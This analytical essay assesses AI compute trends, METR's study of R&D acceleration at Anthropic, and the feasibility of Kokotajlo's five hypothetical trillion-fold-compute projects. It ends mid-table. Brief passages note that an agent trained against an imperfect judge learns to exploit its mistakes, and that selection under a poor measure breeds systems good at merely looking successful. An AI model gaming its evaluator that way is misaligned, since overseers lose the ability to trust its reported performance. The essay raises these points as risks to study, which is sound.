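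But a shortage of chips also explains why OpenAI didn't train a larger model. Each earlier numbered GPT model had used roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before, and another such increase would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. Josh You of Epoch AI, cited in Transformer, estimated that a run of that size would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. Reasoning training could improve the model with less compute, so OpenAI had reason to choose it even if a larger pretraining run would also have helped. The later fall in OpenAI's loss suggests that pretraining was still yielding improvements.

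Benchmark scores still rose quickly in 2025, largely without bigger training runs. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best systems had gone since January from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than a hundred fields, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days.

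Epoch AI combines many such tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites an observed pattern in which five extra points go with a doubling of the length of task a model completes with 80% reliability, measured in human working time. By that rule of thumb, 14 points a year means tasks about seven times longer each year, and 6 points means tasks a little over twice as long.

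Part of this difference came from extra compute for reinforcement learning, not just from better methods. At first, reinforcement learning used a very small share of total compute, so developers could increase its compute much faster than they could buy chips. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the growing length of tasks that models can complete, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute spending and could grow only about as fast as the total.

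### METR's study of Anthropic

Evidence from inside one company has so far gone against that prediction. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined internal records at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for its report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

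METR's work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

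METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which included models that Anthropic had not released. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

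METR ruled out only faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as the cause of the change of pace. Its compute still grew, and that growth may account for much of the progress in both periods.

METR thinks AI now causes most of the acceleration, and guesses about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have progressed at roughly 1.2 times its former rate without the extra help from AI. Much of that help came from models assisting human researchers rather than doing research alone. METR also thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

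The evidence for the 80% is weaker than the evidence for the speed-up. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave these answers very little weight because people answered with little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. A programmer who finishes a day's work in an hour may still have to wait a week for an experiment to run.

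The 1.9 estimate also depends on how METR chose and grouped the models, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different versions of the analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Including unreleased models raises the estimate, and Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 without the newest ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

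Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

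Other evidence suggests AI played a smaller role. OpenAI's own loss fell steeply in 2026, and the company attributed most of the drop to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR's result, because spending also pays for staff and for the compute used in experiments, and either can speed up research while training compute grows at its old rate. But their finding is a good reason to treat the 80% as a guess.

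### Benchmarks and real work

All these measures of progress depend on automatically scored tasks, and Naam argues that they greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares two kinds of estimate. One converts a model's score on the capabilities index into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. The other uses OpenAI's and Google's records of how often AI succeeded at tasks their own staff gave it.

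At 80% reliability, Naam finds a real task length of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The estimates from the index are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six hours and nine hours. The original *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, overestimated task length by a factor of more than 100. Naam also finds that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or the METR trend implied, so the gap was widening.

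METR measures a task by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and it had already recognised that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A task that counts as five hours on METR's scale might take a member of OpenAI's staff half an hour. This difference in speed explains much of the gap, though Naam points out that his factors of 33 and 41 are larger than ten.

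The 80% threshold also makes the result sensitive to failures that have little to do with a task's length. If 15% of requests fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks, the model has to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short ones. Naam adjusted OpenAI's reported figure upward to 16 minutes to allow for this, though it is somewhat uncertain how large the adjustment should be.

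A constant gap would not delay advanced AI much. If task lengths doubled every four months, real work that was 41 times behind the benchmark would reach the benchmark's present level in less than two years. Naam's claim about growth is therefore the stronger one, but it rests on a few months of data. Staff may also give a better model harder work, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved. METR's list of uncertainties, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes errors in both directions. Anthropic's index favours tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress, but it has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects.

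Naam's data and OpenAI's mathematical results can both be right, because they concern different kinds of work. A mathematical problem is clearly stated and others can check the proof, whereas an ordinary request inside a company often depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, and its success may be a matter of judgement. METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks for the same reason. Transformative AI would also have to do much of the less clearly defined work, for which there is still no long series of measurements to compare with the growth of compute.

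## A trillion times more compute for game players and language models

Two of Kokotajlo's five projects enlarge systems that already existed in 2020. OmegaStar is a giant version of AlphaStar, and Amp(GPT-7) is a giant version of GPT-3 that calls itself a great many times. They are the easiest of the five to check, because developers have since built small systems similar to both.

### OmegaStar

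AlphaStar has about 10^8 parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses (the connections between nerve cells). Kokotajlo makes the network 10^7 times larger, which brings it to 10^15 parameters, his figure for the human brain. If the larger network plays as much StarCraft as AlphaStar did, training costs 10^7 times more, or 10^30 FLOP. He then gives it the same amount of practice on every game in the online shop Steam, which had about 30,000:

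10^30 × 30,000 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* rounds this to 10^34 and calls it a tenth of the budget, though it is closer to a third. OmegaStar would rotate through the games in short sessions, because a network that learns tasks one after another tends to forget the earlier ones. Kokotajlo would use some of the remaining compute to train the network on text, pictures and video by having it predict missing words and later frames. He would also connect it to a chat service with billions of users and reward it for keeping them engaged.

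The plan requires a single network to do much more than each of AlphaStar's networks did. StarCraft has three races, each with its own units, and DeepMind (2019) used a separate network for each race. The 10^23 FLOP went into training twelve networks in all, most of which were opponents trained to find weaknesses in the main three.

### How much practice a larger network needs

The 10^30 figure depends on the assumption that a larger model needs no more data than a small one to reach the same level of play. Kokotajlo considers this settled for transformers but less certain for AlphaStar's design. Some people he consulted worried about vanishing gradients, where the signal that corrects each parameter fades as it travels back through the network. This could make a larger game player worse than a small one. Everyone he asked still thought the assumption was probably right.

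But merely matching AlphaStar at StarCraft would be a disappointing result for ten million times the compute. Kokotajlo expects OmegaStar to play much better than AlphaStar and to pick up general skills, and for that the amount of practice may matter as much as the size of the network. Across all its games, OmegaStar gets 30,000 times AlphaStar's experience but has 10^7 times as many parameters, so it gets about 1/330 as much experience per parameter.

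Nobody knows whether the Chinchilla rule, that parameters and data should grow together, holds for game players this large. If it does, the best use of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would be to train a network of about 5 × 10^13 parameters, a twentieth as many as Kokotajlo's brain-sized network has, and to have it practise each game 18 times as long as AlphaStar practised StarCraft. Training a brain-sized network with proportionally more practice would take 10^37 FLOP, a hundred times the fairy's whole budget.

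### Rewards and recorded play

Reinforcement learning also needs a score to learn from. StarCraft has one, since each match ends in a win or a loss, but a game about running a farm or exploring a planet may not. In *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Adam worried that having to design a reward by hand for every game would hold up the whole project. He thought AlphaStar had partly avoided this problem by learning from human play.

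That only changes what people have to provide. According to Scientific American, AlphaStar first imitated nearly a million human games, then trained against other versions of itself. At ten minutes a match, a million games come to roughly 170,000 hours of play. Few other games have this much recorded human play.

For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) assembled what they describe as the largest collection of gameplay video labeled with the players' actions. They searched the internet for videos that show the player's button presses in a corner of the screen, and trained a network to read them. The collection covers more than 1,000 games but only 40,000 hours. Just 91 games have more than 100 hours, and 15 have more than 1,000.

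A learning program must also be able to run the game, and most commercial games provide no way to do this. Magne and colleagues wrote software that takes over a game's clock, so that a program can advance the game one frame at a time. It works with any game that relies on the system clock, as many do. They still needed people to judge whether their agent had completed each task.

Google DeepMind has used a language model to judge an agent's performance. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays three-dimensional games from the screen image, with a keyboard and mouse. In a new world, one model proposes a task, the agent attempts it, and another model scores the attempt. DeepMind reports that the agent learned new skills from scratch this way. A project could therefore produce rewards for 30,000 games without a designer for each one, and in the fairy's world a large language model could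 do the scoring, if somebody in 2020 thought of it. But OmegaStar would train for a very long time, and an agent that trains long enough against an imperfect judge will also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Whether skill carries over

Kokotajlo hopes that such a large network would start to use what it learned in one game to play another, which researchers call transfer. Playing many games well doesn't prove transfer, because the network could have learned a separate routine for each. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, counts success on unseen games as an additional test. Its example is a 2022 project that trained one network on 41 Atari games and then measured how well it could learn five others.

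More recently, NitroGen trained a network on every game in its collection except one, then trained it further on a limited amount of play from the missing game. For comparison, it trained an identical network on the missing game alone, with the same data and compute. Training on the other games raised the task completion rate by 10% on average, and by up to 52% for one kind of task when only 30 hours of play were available. These are relative gains, so a 10% gain would raise a completion rate of 40% to 44%. The test covered only two games, and the agent learned by imitation, not by reinforcement.

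Agents built on language models seem to do better. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini that DeepMind trained further on seven commercial games and some research environments, mostly with recordings of human players. DeepMind then tested it on games it had kept out of training, including Minecraft and ASKA. Gemini's training text included a great deal about Minecraft but little about ASKA, a Viking survival game that first went on sale in June 2024. DeepMind reports that SIMA 2 performed robustly in unfamiliar games and came much closer to human players than its previous agent did.

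*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, makes a similar claim for an agent trained on more than 500 billion tokens from games, websites and ordinary computer use. The agent succeeded about twice as often as the best earlier model on Minecraft tasks, and its performance in unfamiliar browser games was close to that of people playing them for the first time. Both sets of results come from the developers themselves.

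Reinforcement learning has produced large gains within a single game. The survey describes an agent tested on two side quests that its developers had left out of training. After reinforcement learning, its success rate rose from 34% to 80% on one quest and from 48% to 84% on the other. These were new tasks in a familiar game, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to a different game.

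So the broadest game players of 2025 began as language models and learned games afterwards. Kokotajlo's plan reverses this order, starting with games and using leftover compute for text. The order may not matter much, since OmegaStar would train on both. But DeepMind notes that game agents trained from scratch mostly failed outside the settings they were trained in, which suggests that text and images would supply much of OmegaStar's general ability.

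Modest transfer today is weak evidence against strong transfer at the imagined scale, because even Grok 4's training used about 60 million times less compute than the 3 × 10^34 FLOP for OmegaStar's games. Kokotajlo's later suggestion that OmegaStar should be superhuman at all games is also weakly supported, because it relies on AlphaStar having been superhuman at StarCraft. DeepMind ranked AlphaStar above 99.8% of active players, which leaves room for people who could beat it. Kokotajlo also mentions that opponents could sometimes trick it into making the same stupid mistake repeatedly.

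### Amp(GPT-7)

The second project starts with a transformer that Kokotajlo calls GPT-7, which has 10^17 parameters and is trained on 10^17 data points from the world's text, audio and video. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per data point, training takes 6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP. This is six times the figure he gives and more than half of the fairy's budget.

"Amp" stands for amplification, which means organising many calls to a model so that they can do what one call can't. Members of the public would first write a library of functions for GPT-7. One function might break a vague question into precise ones, another might pick the most plausible answer from a list, and others would search the web or click on a link. Developers would then train GPT-7 to use these functions and write new ones. A fact-checking function, for example, would split an article into paragraphs,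 pull out the factual claims, write a search query for each and compare the results with the text. A function that writes articles could then call the fact-checker.

Kokotajlo calls the largest of these structures bureaucracies. The most advanced would run continually, leave notes for its future self, make and carry out plans, and keep a text file that states its goals. He proposes finding good ones by selection. Developers would create 50,000 different bureaucracies, let each make 10^8 calls to GPT-7, copy and vary the most successful, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. If a call is like a second of thought, each bureaucracy would do about three years of thinking.

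He worked out the cost of the search as

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 × 10^17 × 6 = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

A commenter pointed out that the six should be a two, because the search only runs the model and doesn't train it. Kokotajlo accepted the correction, which lowers the estimate for the search to 5 × 10^34 FLOP. The same commenter noticed a larger error in the other direction. The formula underestimates the compute because it counts one token per call, but a call that reads a paragraph and writes an answer uses hundreds or thousands of tokens.

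| Part of the plan | FLOP | Share of the fairy's 10^35 |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar, 30,000 games | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| GPT-7, training | 6 × 10^34 | 60% |
| Search, Kokotajlo's figure | 1.5 × 10^35 | 150% |
| Search, 2 FLOP per parameter, one token per call | 5 × 10^34 | 50% |
| Search, 2 FLOP per parameter, 1,000 tokens per call | 5 × 10^37 | 500 times the budget |

With 1,000 tokens per call, the compute left after training GPT-7 could still run about 1,400 bureaucracies over 1,400 generations. The correction makes the plan much smaller, and nobody knows whether the smaller version would be enough.

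Selection also takes time, because each generation must wait for the previous one. If the calls within a bureaucracy also wait for each other, the full search is a chain of 5 × 10^12 calls, which would take about 160 years at a millisecond per call. The fairy avoids this wait by making every computer faster. A company that reached 10^35 FLOP by buying more chips would still have to wait, although a bureaucracy could shorten the wait by making many of its calls at the same time.

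### Where 10^17 data points would come from

Text alone can't supply this much. One large public collection of web pages holds 240 trillion tokens before filtering, and GPT-7 would need about 400 times as many. Kokotajlo relies on video and audio for the rest, and how many tokens they supply depends on how finely one divides them. NitroGen's network turns each video frame into 256 tokens. At 24 frames a second, 10^17 tokens is about 4.5 billion hours of video. At one frame a second, it is about 110 billion hours. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so counting 24 frames a second exaggerates how much there is to learn.

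A game player has an advantage here because it makes new data whenever it plays. Reasoning models make their own data in a similar way, but they too need problems with checkable answers.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Adam objected that nobody had shown which tasks would improve, or when, and asked why Kokotajlo had stopped at GPT-7 rather than GPT-8 or GPT-9. He saw reason to expect big gains only on tasks where GPT-3 or its predecessors had already made them.

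The researcher Joe Carlsmith raised a similar doubt in a later exchange with Kokotajlo. He cited DeepMind's finding that the large model Gopher gained less from its size in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense than in other subjects, and that smaller models sometimes beat it. DeepMind thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical reasoning. Language models have since become very good at mathematics, but developers had added reinforcement learning by then, so DeepMind may have been right about scale alone. It's unclear whether researchers in the fairy's world would have found that extra step by the end of 2020, but they already had reinforcement learning, and with a trillion times more compute they could easily have tried it on language models.

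### Small versions of the same design

Parts of Amp(GPT-7) now exist, built on models with a tiny fraction of its compute. SIMA 2 receives its own earlier reasoning along with recent images from the game, which is a simple form of the notes that Kokotajlo's bureaucracies leave for themselves. It makes plans, talks to the user and controls 96 keys and a mouse. When it learns in a new world, a second model sets its tasks and a third scores its performance.

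AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works much like the selection half of the design. Language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed by Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that, according to Google, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

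DeepMind needed only thousands of samples from its models for a problem, so selection over the output of language models can produce new and useful results at a very modest scale. Kokotajlo's search would test 2.5 billion bureaucracies, each for 10^8 calls. A computer can score DeepMind's results almost instantly by counting multiplications or measuring wasted capacity. Kokotajlo's bureaucracies, however, would do three subjective years of open-ended work, and his post doesn't say how anyone would decide which of 50,000 had done best. If the measure were poor, 50,000 generations of selection would produce bureaucracies that are very good at looking successful.

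### Inputs and outcomes

The reviewer who praised Kokotajlo for fixing the amount of compute first was much less impressed by his examples. The question was what projects could achieve with a trillion times more compute, but the reviewer argued that the examples describe the inputs and leave readers to imagine the outcomes.

The reviewer scaled Amp(GPT-7) down to GPT-3's training budget. That budget would cover a search with about 1,600 variants over 1,600 generations, in which each variant makes about 100,000 calls, or roughly a day of subjective time. (The review gives 10,000 calls at one point, but the rest of its arithmetic fits 100,000.) Nobody had run this search, although OpenAI had thought GPT-3 worth building on the same budget. The reviewer asked what 1,600 generations are too few for, if they are too few, and why 50,000 would be enough. The reviewer also thought a single sentence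 saying that we could greatly enlarge language models, game players and various simulations would have worked nearly as well as the examples.

Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for his designs. The post was already long, and he had hoped to answer readers' objections to particular projects in the comments. He also didn't want to publish something close to a recipe for dangerous AI, and a strong argument that the designs would work would have made the post more like one. He chose twelve orders of magnitude for the same reason, although he believed he could have made much the same point with six, but not with three.

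He has since outlined the argument he left out. It extends the trends in what existing systems can do, then allows for abilities that appeared only as models grew, such as learning a task from a few examples. He suggests that experts in 2010 who read a description of Amp(GPT-7) would have doubted it could even write grammatical English, because they knew nothing of these trends.

This explains why the argument is missing, but the outline doesn't supply it. Trends in prediction error extend more smoothly than trends in abilities. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, tries to convert effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) directly into abilities. GPT-4 did about one human standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. From this and other comparisons,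 Redwood estimates a gain of about one standard deviation for each tenfold increase, with big error bars.

If that rate held for twelve tenfold increases, the result would be twelve standard deviations above the starting point. On a normally distributed trait, only about eight people alive would be even six above the average, so the human scale has no meaning that far out. The estimate supports Kokotajlo's sense that twelve orders of magnitude is an enormous amount, but it is based on exam results over an increase of about a tenth as many orders of magnitude.

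Even a very capable system would need some way to change the world. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, said he would struggle to describe how OmegaStar could automate much of the economy or speed up AI research. Kokotajlo suggested listing the skills that would make an AI transformative or dangerous, such as planning, persuasion and an understanding of its own situation, then asking whether the training rewards those skills, whether the network is large enough to hold them, and whether training lasts long enough for them to develop. This is a better argument than the size of the budget, though it supports some parts of the plan more than others. Strategy games reward planning, and a chat service trained for engagement rewards persuasion, but neither gives OmegaStar much practice at running a laboratory or a business.

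The choice of twelve orders of magnitude over six matters more now than it did in 2021. xAI has already passed 10^26 FLOP, which is three orders of magnitude above the projects of 2020. Six orders of magnitude is 10^29 FLOP, about 200 times Grok 4's training compute, and the largest run would reach it in late 2028 if growth continued at 5× a year from Grok 4. A million times AlphaStar's compute would train a network 1,000 times larger on 1,000 games, about as many as NitroGen's collection covers. A million times GPT-3's compute would train a model with 1,000 times its parameters on 300 trillion tokens, a little more than the unfiltered web collection contains. If Kokotajlo was right that six orders of magnitude would have served nearly as well, developers could test smaller versions of these two projects within a few years.

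## A trillion times more compute for evolution, engineering and brain simulation

Kokotajlo's other three projects rely on search and simulation. Crystal Nights reruns evolution, Skunkworks designs machines in simulation, and Neuromorph starts from a scan of a real brain and searches for a working artificial one. These projects would matter most if artificial neural networks turned out to lack something essential that making them larger could not supply, since evolution or a detailed copy of the brain might still produce it.

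### Crystal Nights

Developers would build a planet-sized virtual world, with better physics and graphics than any current video game, and fill it with primitive creatures with varied bodies and minds. Each creature would have a virtual genome, made of pieces of code that parents mix when they reproduce. The developers would then let the world run, for a billion simulated years if necessary.

Cotra estimated what it would cost to repeat the computation that evolution performed, in a derivation that Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes in full. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the typical ancestor over that time she took a nematode, a tiny worm. She assumed that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any moment and that each one's nervous system did the equivalent of 10^4 FLOP/s:

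10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Today's humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, together do nearly as much computation as the worms. But the human population reached the billions only very recently, while tiny animals have probably been about as numerous as they are now all along.

The result is a million times the fairy's 10^35 FLOP, and it may be too low. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure allows only about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. The neuron model in Neuromorph needs 1.2 million FLOP/s. With that model, the worms alone would take about 4 × 10^45 FLOP, and the gap would be more than ten orders of magnitude instead of six.

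Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. Their neuron models need from about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, for models that treat many neurons as one unit, to about 10^10, for models that divide each cell into many parts. Over a billion years, these inputs give between 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's estimate is just below this range. The paper's own lower end is a thousand times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

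### Where a factor of a million might come from

Kokotajlo thinks developers could close the gap because evolution is a very wasteful way to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also consider it wasteful, because much of natural selection is driven by contests between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep occurring. They expect that avoiding such waste would reduce the compute needed by many orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for saying whether it would be 5, 10 or 25.

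Kokotajlo thinks that starting with large-brained land animals could save one or two orders of magnitude of compute. The savings would come mostly from leaving out the worms, not from skipping the early years, because land animals have existed for more than half of the 600 million years. Ten million creatures with human-sized brains, more than the number of people alive before farming, would need 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Cotra's figure for the worms. The fairy's budget could run this population for about 320,000 years.

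But somebody would have to design the first brain. Developers in 2020 didn't know how to program a working mammal brain, and if they had known, they would hardly have needed to rerun evolution. They could give the creatures artificial neural networks instead, but rerunning evolution is supposed to be useful when such networks are missing something.

Kokotajlo would also remove some of the natural disadvantages of large brains. In nature a large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. The virtual creatures could have large brains without these drawbacks, come back to life after dying, and pass parts of their trained brains to their offspring. These changes should make intelligence an advantage in fewer generations. However, the developers would still have to simulate every neuron, so each generation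 would take more compute.

The boldest suggestion is to select for intelligence directly. Kokotajlo imagines monoliths that give out food when a creature solves a reasoning puzzle, and compares this with dog breeding, which changed dogs much faster than wolves evolved in the wild. But dog breeders worked largely with variation that wolves already had, so their success is better evidence that selection can quickly adjust existing traits than that it can quickly create new abilities. The puzzles would also have to start easy and get harder in small steps, so developers would need some idea of which simple abilities lead to general intelligence.

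These savings multiply, so three 100-fold savings would close a millionfold gap. Nobody has measured any of them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that engineers don't currently tend to design things much better than evolution does. If that also holds for designing minds, he has good reason to doubt that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough.

### The cost of a world

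Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP covers simulating brains but not the environment around them. Sempere points out that to train AlphaGo, DeepMind had to simulate the Go board as well as the network. The extra compute depends on the environment being simulated. Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is negligible here, but a planet with a realistic atmosphere might need more than any existing supercomputer could provide.

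Cotra had considered the compute needed to simulate the environment and left it out. She wrote that game-playing agents use roughly as much compute as the games they play, and she expected the agents' compute to keep up. In the comments on the forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, one reader tried to check whether that would be enough to simulate a whole planet. If the simulated world may use 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, a little less than half of what the brains use, then each 10-metre by 10-metre square gets about 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly what a good graphics card can do. That seems enough for a detailed landscape, but it isn't enough to give every worm its own detailed surroundings. With 10^11 FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings, the total would rise by seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP.

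This check assumes a budget of 10^41 FLOP, but Kokotajlo's scenario provides only 10^35. Simulating the same planet would use all of that in about 800 simulated years, even without simulating any brains. Developers would therefore have to reduce the compute for the environment as much as the compute for brains. Evolving intelligence in fewer simulated years would reduce both, but a simpler model of the neuron would reduce only the compute for brains.

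Published guesses differ widely about how much compute it would take to simulate the world in which intelligence evolves. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects several, including 10^45 FLOP, based on thermodynamics, and 10^60 FLOP, for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. Shulman and Bostrom think such realism is unnecessary, because a simple world built to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They may well be right, but nobody knows how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence.

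### Whether evolution was lucky

Even with 10^41 FLOP and a perfect copy of the early Earth, a second run of evolution might not produce intelligent life. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as we do. Our existence therefore may not tell us whether evolution usually produces intelligence or did so here only by extraordinary luck.

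Philosophers disagree about what our existence implies about how easily intelligence evolves. Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Every evolved observer comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so you can't infer from your own existence whether this is common. The self-indication assumption adds that you should favour theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so this assumption makes easy evolution overwhelmingly more likely, even before you consider fossil evidence.

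That is a strong conclusion to draw from an assumption about how to reason, and the assumption has other strange results. Anyone who accepts the assumption and gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like them must become certain that they live in one. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that would count under the self-sampling assumption alone, and find it in abilities that evolved outside the human line. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

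Learning and tool use therefore probably don't need great luck to evolve once animals have nervous systems. But all these species inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and only humans reached human-level intelligence. Luck could have been needed before the octopus and human lines separated, or in the last step from clever animals to people. Crystal Nights could avoid needing the earlier luck by starting with creatures that already have nervous systems, but it could still need the later luck. One critique that Ahuja and Schmidt list would raise the compute estimate by up to six orders of magnitude to account for luck, to as much as 10^47 FLOP.

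### Skunkworks

Skunkworks has a real precedent. For a small NASA spacecraft that flew in 2006, engineers used a program that generated antenna designs, simulated how well each would work, varied the best and repeated the process. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* quotes the results: two of the contractor's conventional antennas together had an efficiency of 38%, replacing one with an evolved antenna raised this to 80%, and replacing both raised it to 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one.

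Kokotajlo would run simulations with a million times more compute and have the program try 1,000 variants of a design in each of 1,000 generations. Together these use exactly the twelve orders of magnitude:

10^6 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10^12

The resolution of a simulation grows much more slowly than the compute used to run it. To simulate gas flowing through a rocket engine, for example, engineers divide the space into small cells and advance the flow in short time steps. Halving the width of the cells makes eight times as many of them, and the time steps usually have to be half as long, so the simulation needs sixteen times as much compute. At that rate, a million times more compute would make the cells about 32 times narrower, shrinking them from one millimetre to 0.03 millimetres. This would be very useful, but the smallest eddies in a rocket engine can be smaller still.

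A simulation also needs accurate information about the physics involved. Antennas are unusually easy to simulate because physicists know the equations of electromagnetism very precisely and can easily calculate an antenna's efficiency from them. To simulate the life of a rocket engine, an engineer must also know how its metals crack after repeated heating and how its fuel burns at very high pressure. Much of this information comes from experiments. If a value is wrong, a finer simulation won't correct it, and a search through a million designs is quite likely to pick one that looks good because of the error. Engineers would have to build and test that design to find out, and more compute wouldn't speed up the building and testing.

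Kokotajlo wasn't sure that Skunkworks would be a big deal. He thought it could make weapons of mass destruction easier for small states and other groups to build. He also thought it might help people design nanomachines, given the success of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had already measured, so its success is evidence of what a neural network can do with good experimental data, not of what a more detailed simulation can do.

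AlphaEvolve is a closer comparison. A language model suggested its changes, so it needed far fewer attempts than the million designs, mostly random variations, that Skunkworks would try. Kokotajlo similarly suggested that a copy of OmegaStar could do the designing. Better suggestions can therefore replace much of the brute-force search, but not the physical tests, which AlphaEvolve's problems didn't need.

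### Neuromorph

The last project starts with a scan of a human brain. Kokotajlo assumed that scanners in 2020 weren't good enough to reconstruct anybody's brain. Developers would therefore build a simulated brain that matched the scan as far as possible and fill in the rest with random but biologically plausible details. They would run it for a simulated year and see whether it learned anything. At first it would probably produce gibberish. They would then vary the wiring, the starting conditions and the rules by which neurons change, and try again.

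To simulate each neuron he uses the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes. It costs 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, and a brain has about 10^11 neurons, so a brain costs about 10^17 FLOP/s. A year has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, which makes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Kokotajlo rounds this up to 10^25, and 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains then cost

10^25 × 10^5 × 10^5 = 10^35 FLOP

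Estimates of the compute needed to match a brain are very uncertain. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the subject, told Kokotajlo that more detailed neuron models had become available, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated that such models would need three or four orders of magnitude more compute. Carlsmith's own central estimate for matching the brain's abilities is much lower, about 10^15 FLOP/s. The researcher Tim Dettmers estimated 10^21 FLOP/s, though *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”* disputes his figure and treats the compute needed for brain-like algorithms as an open question.

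| Basis for the estimate | FLOP/s for one brain | FLOP for one simulated year | Brain-years for 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 3 × 10^22 | 3 trillion |
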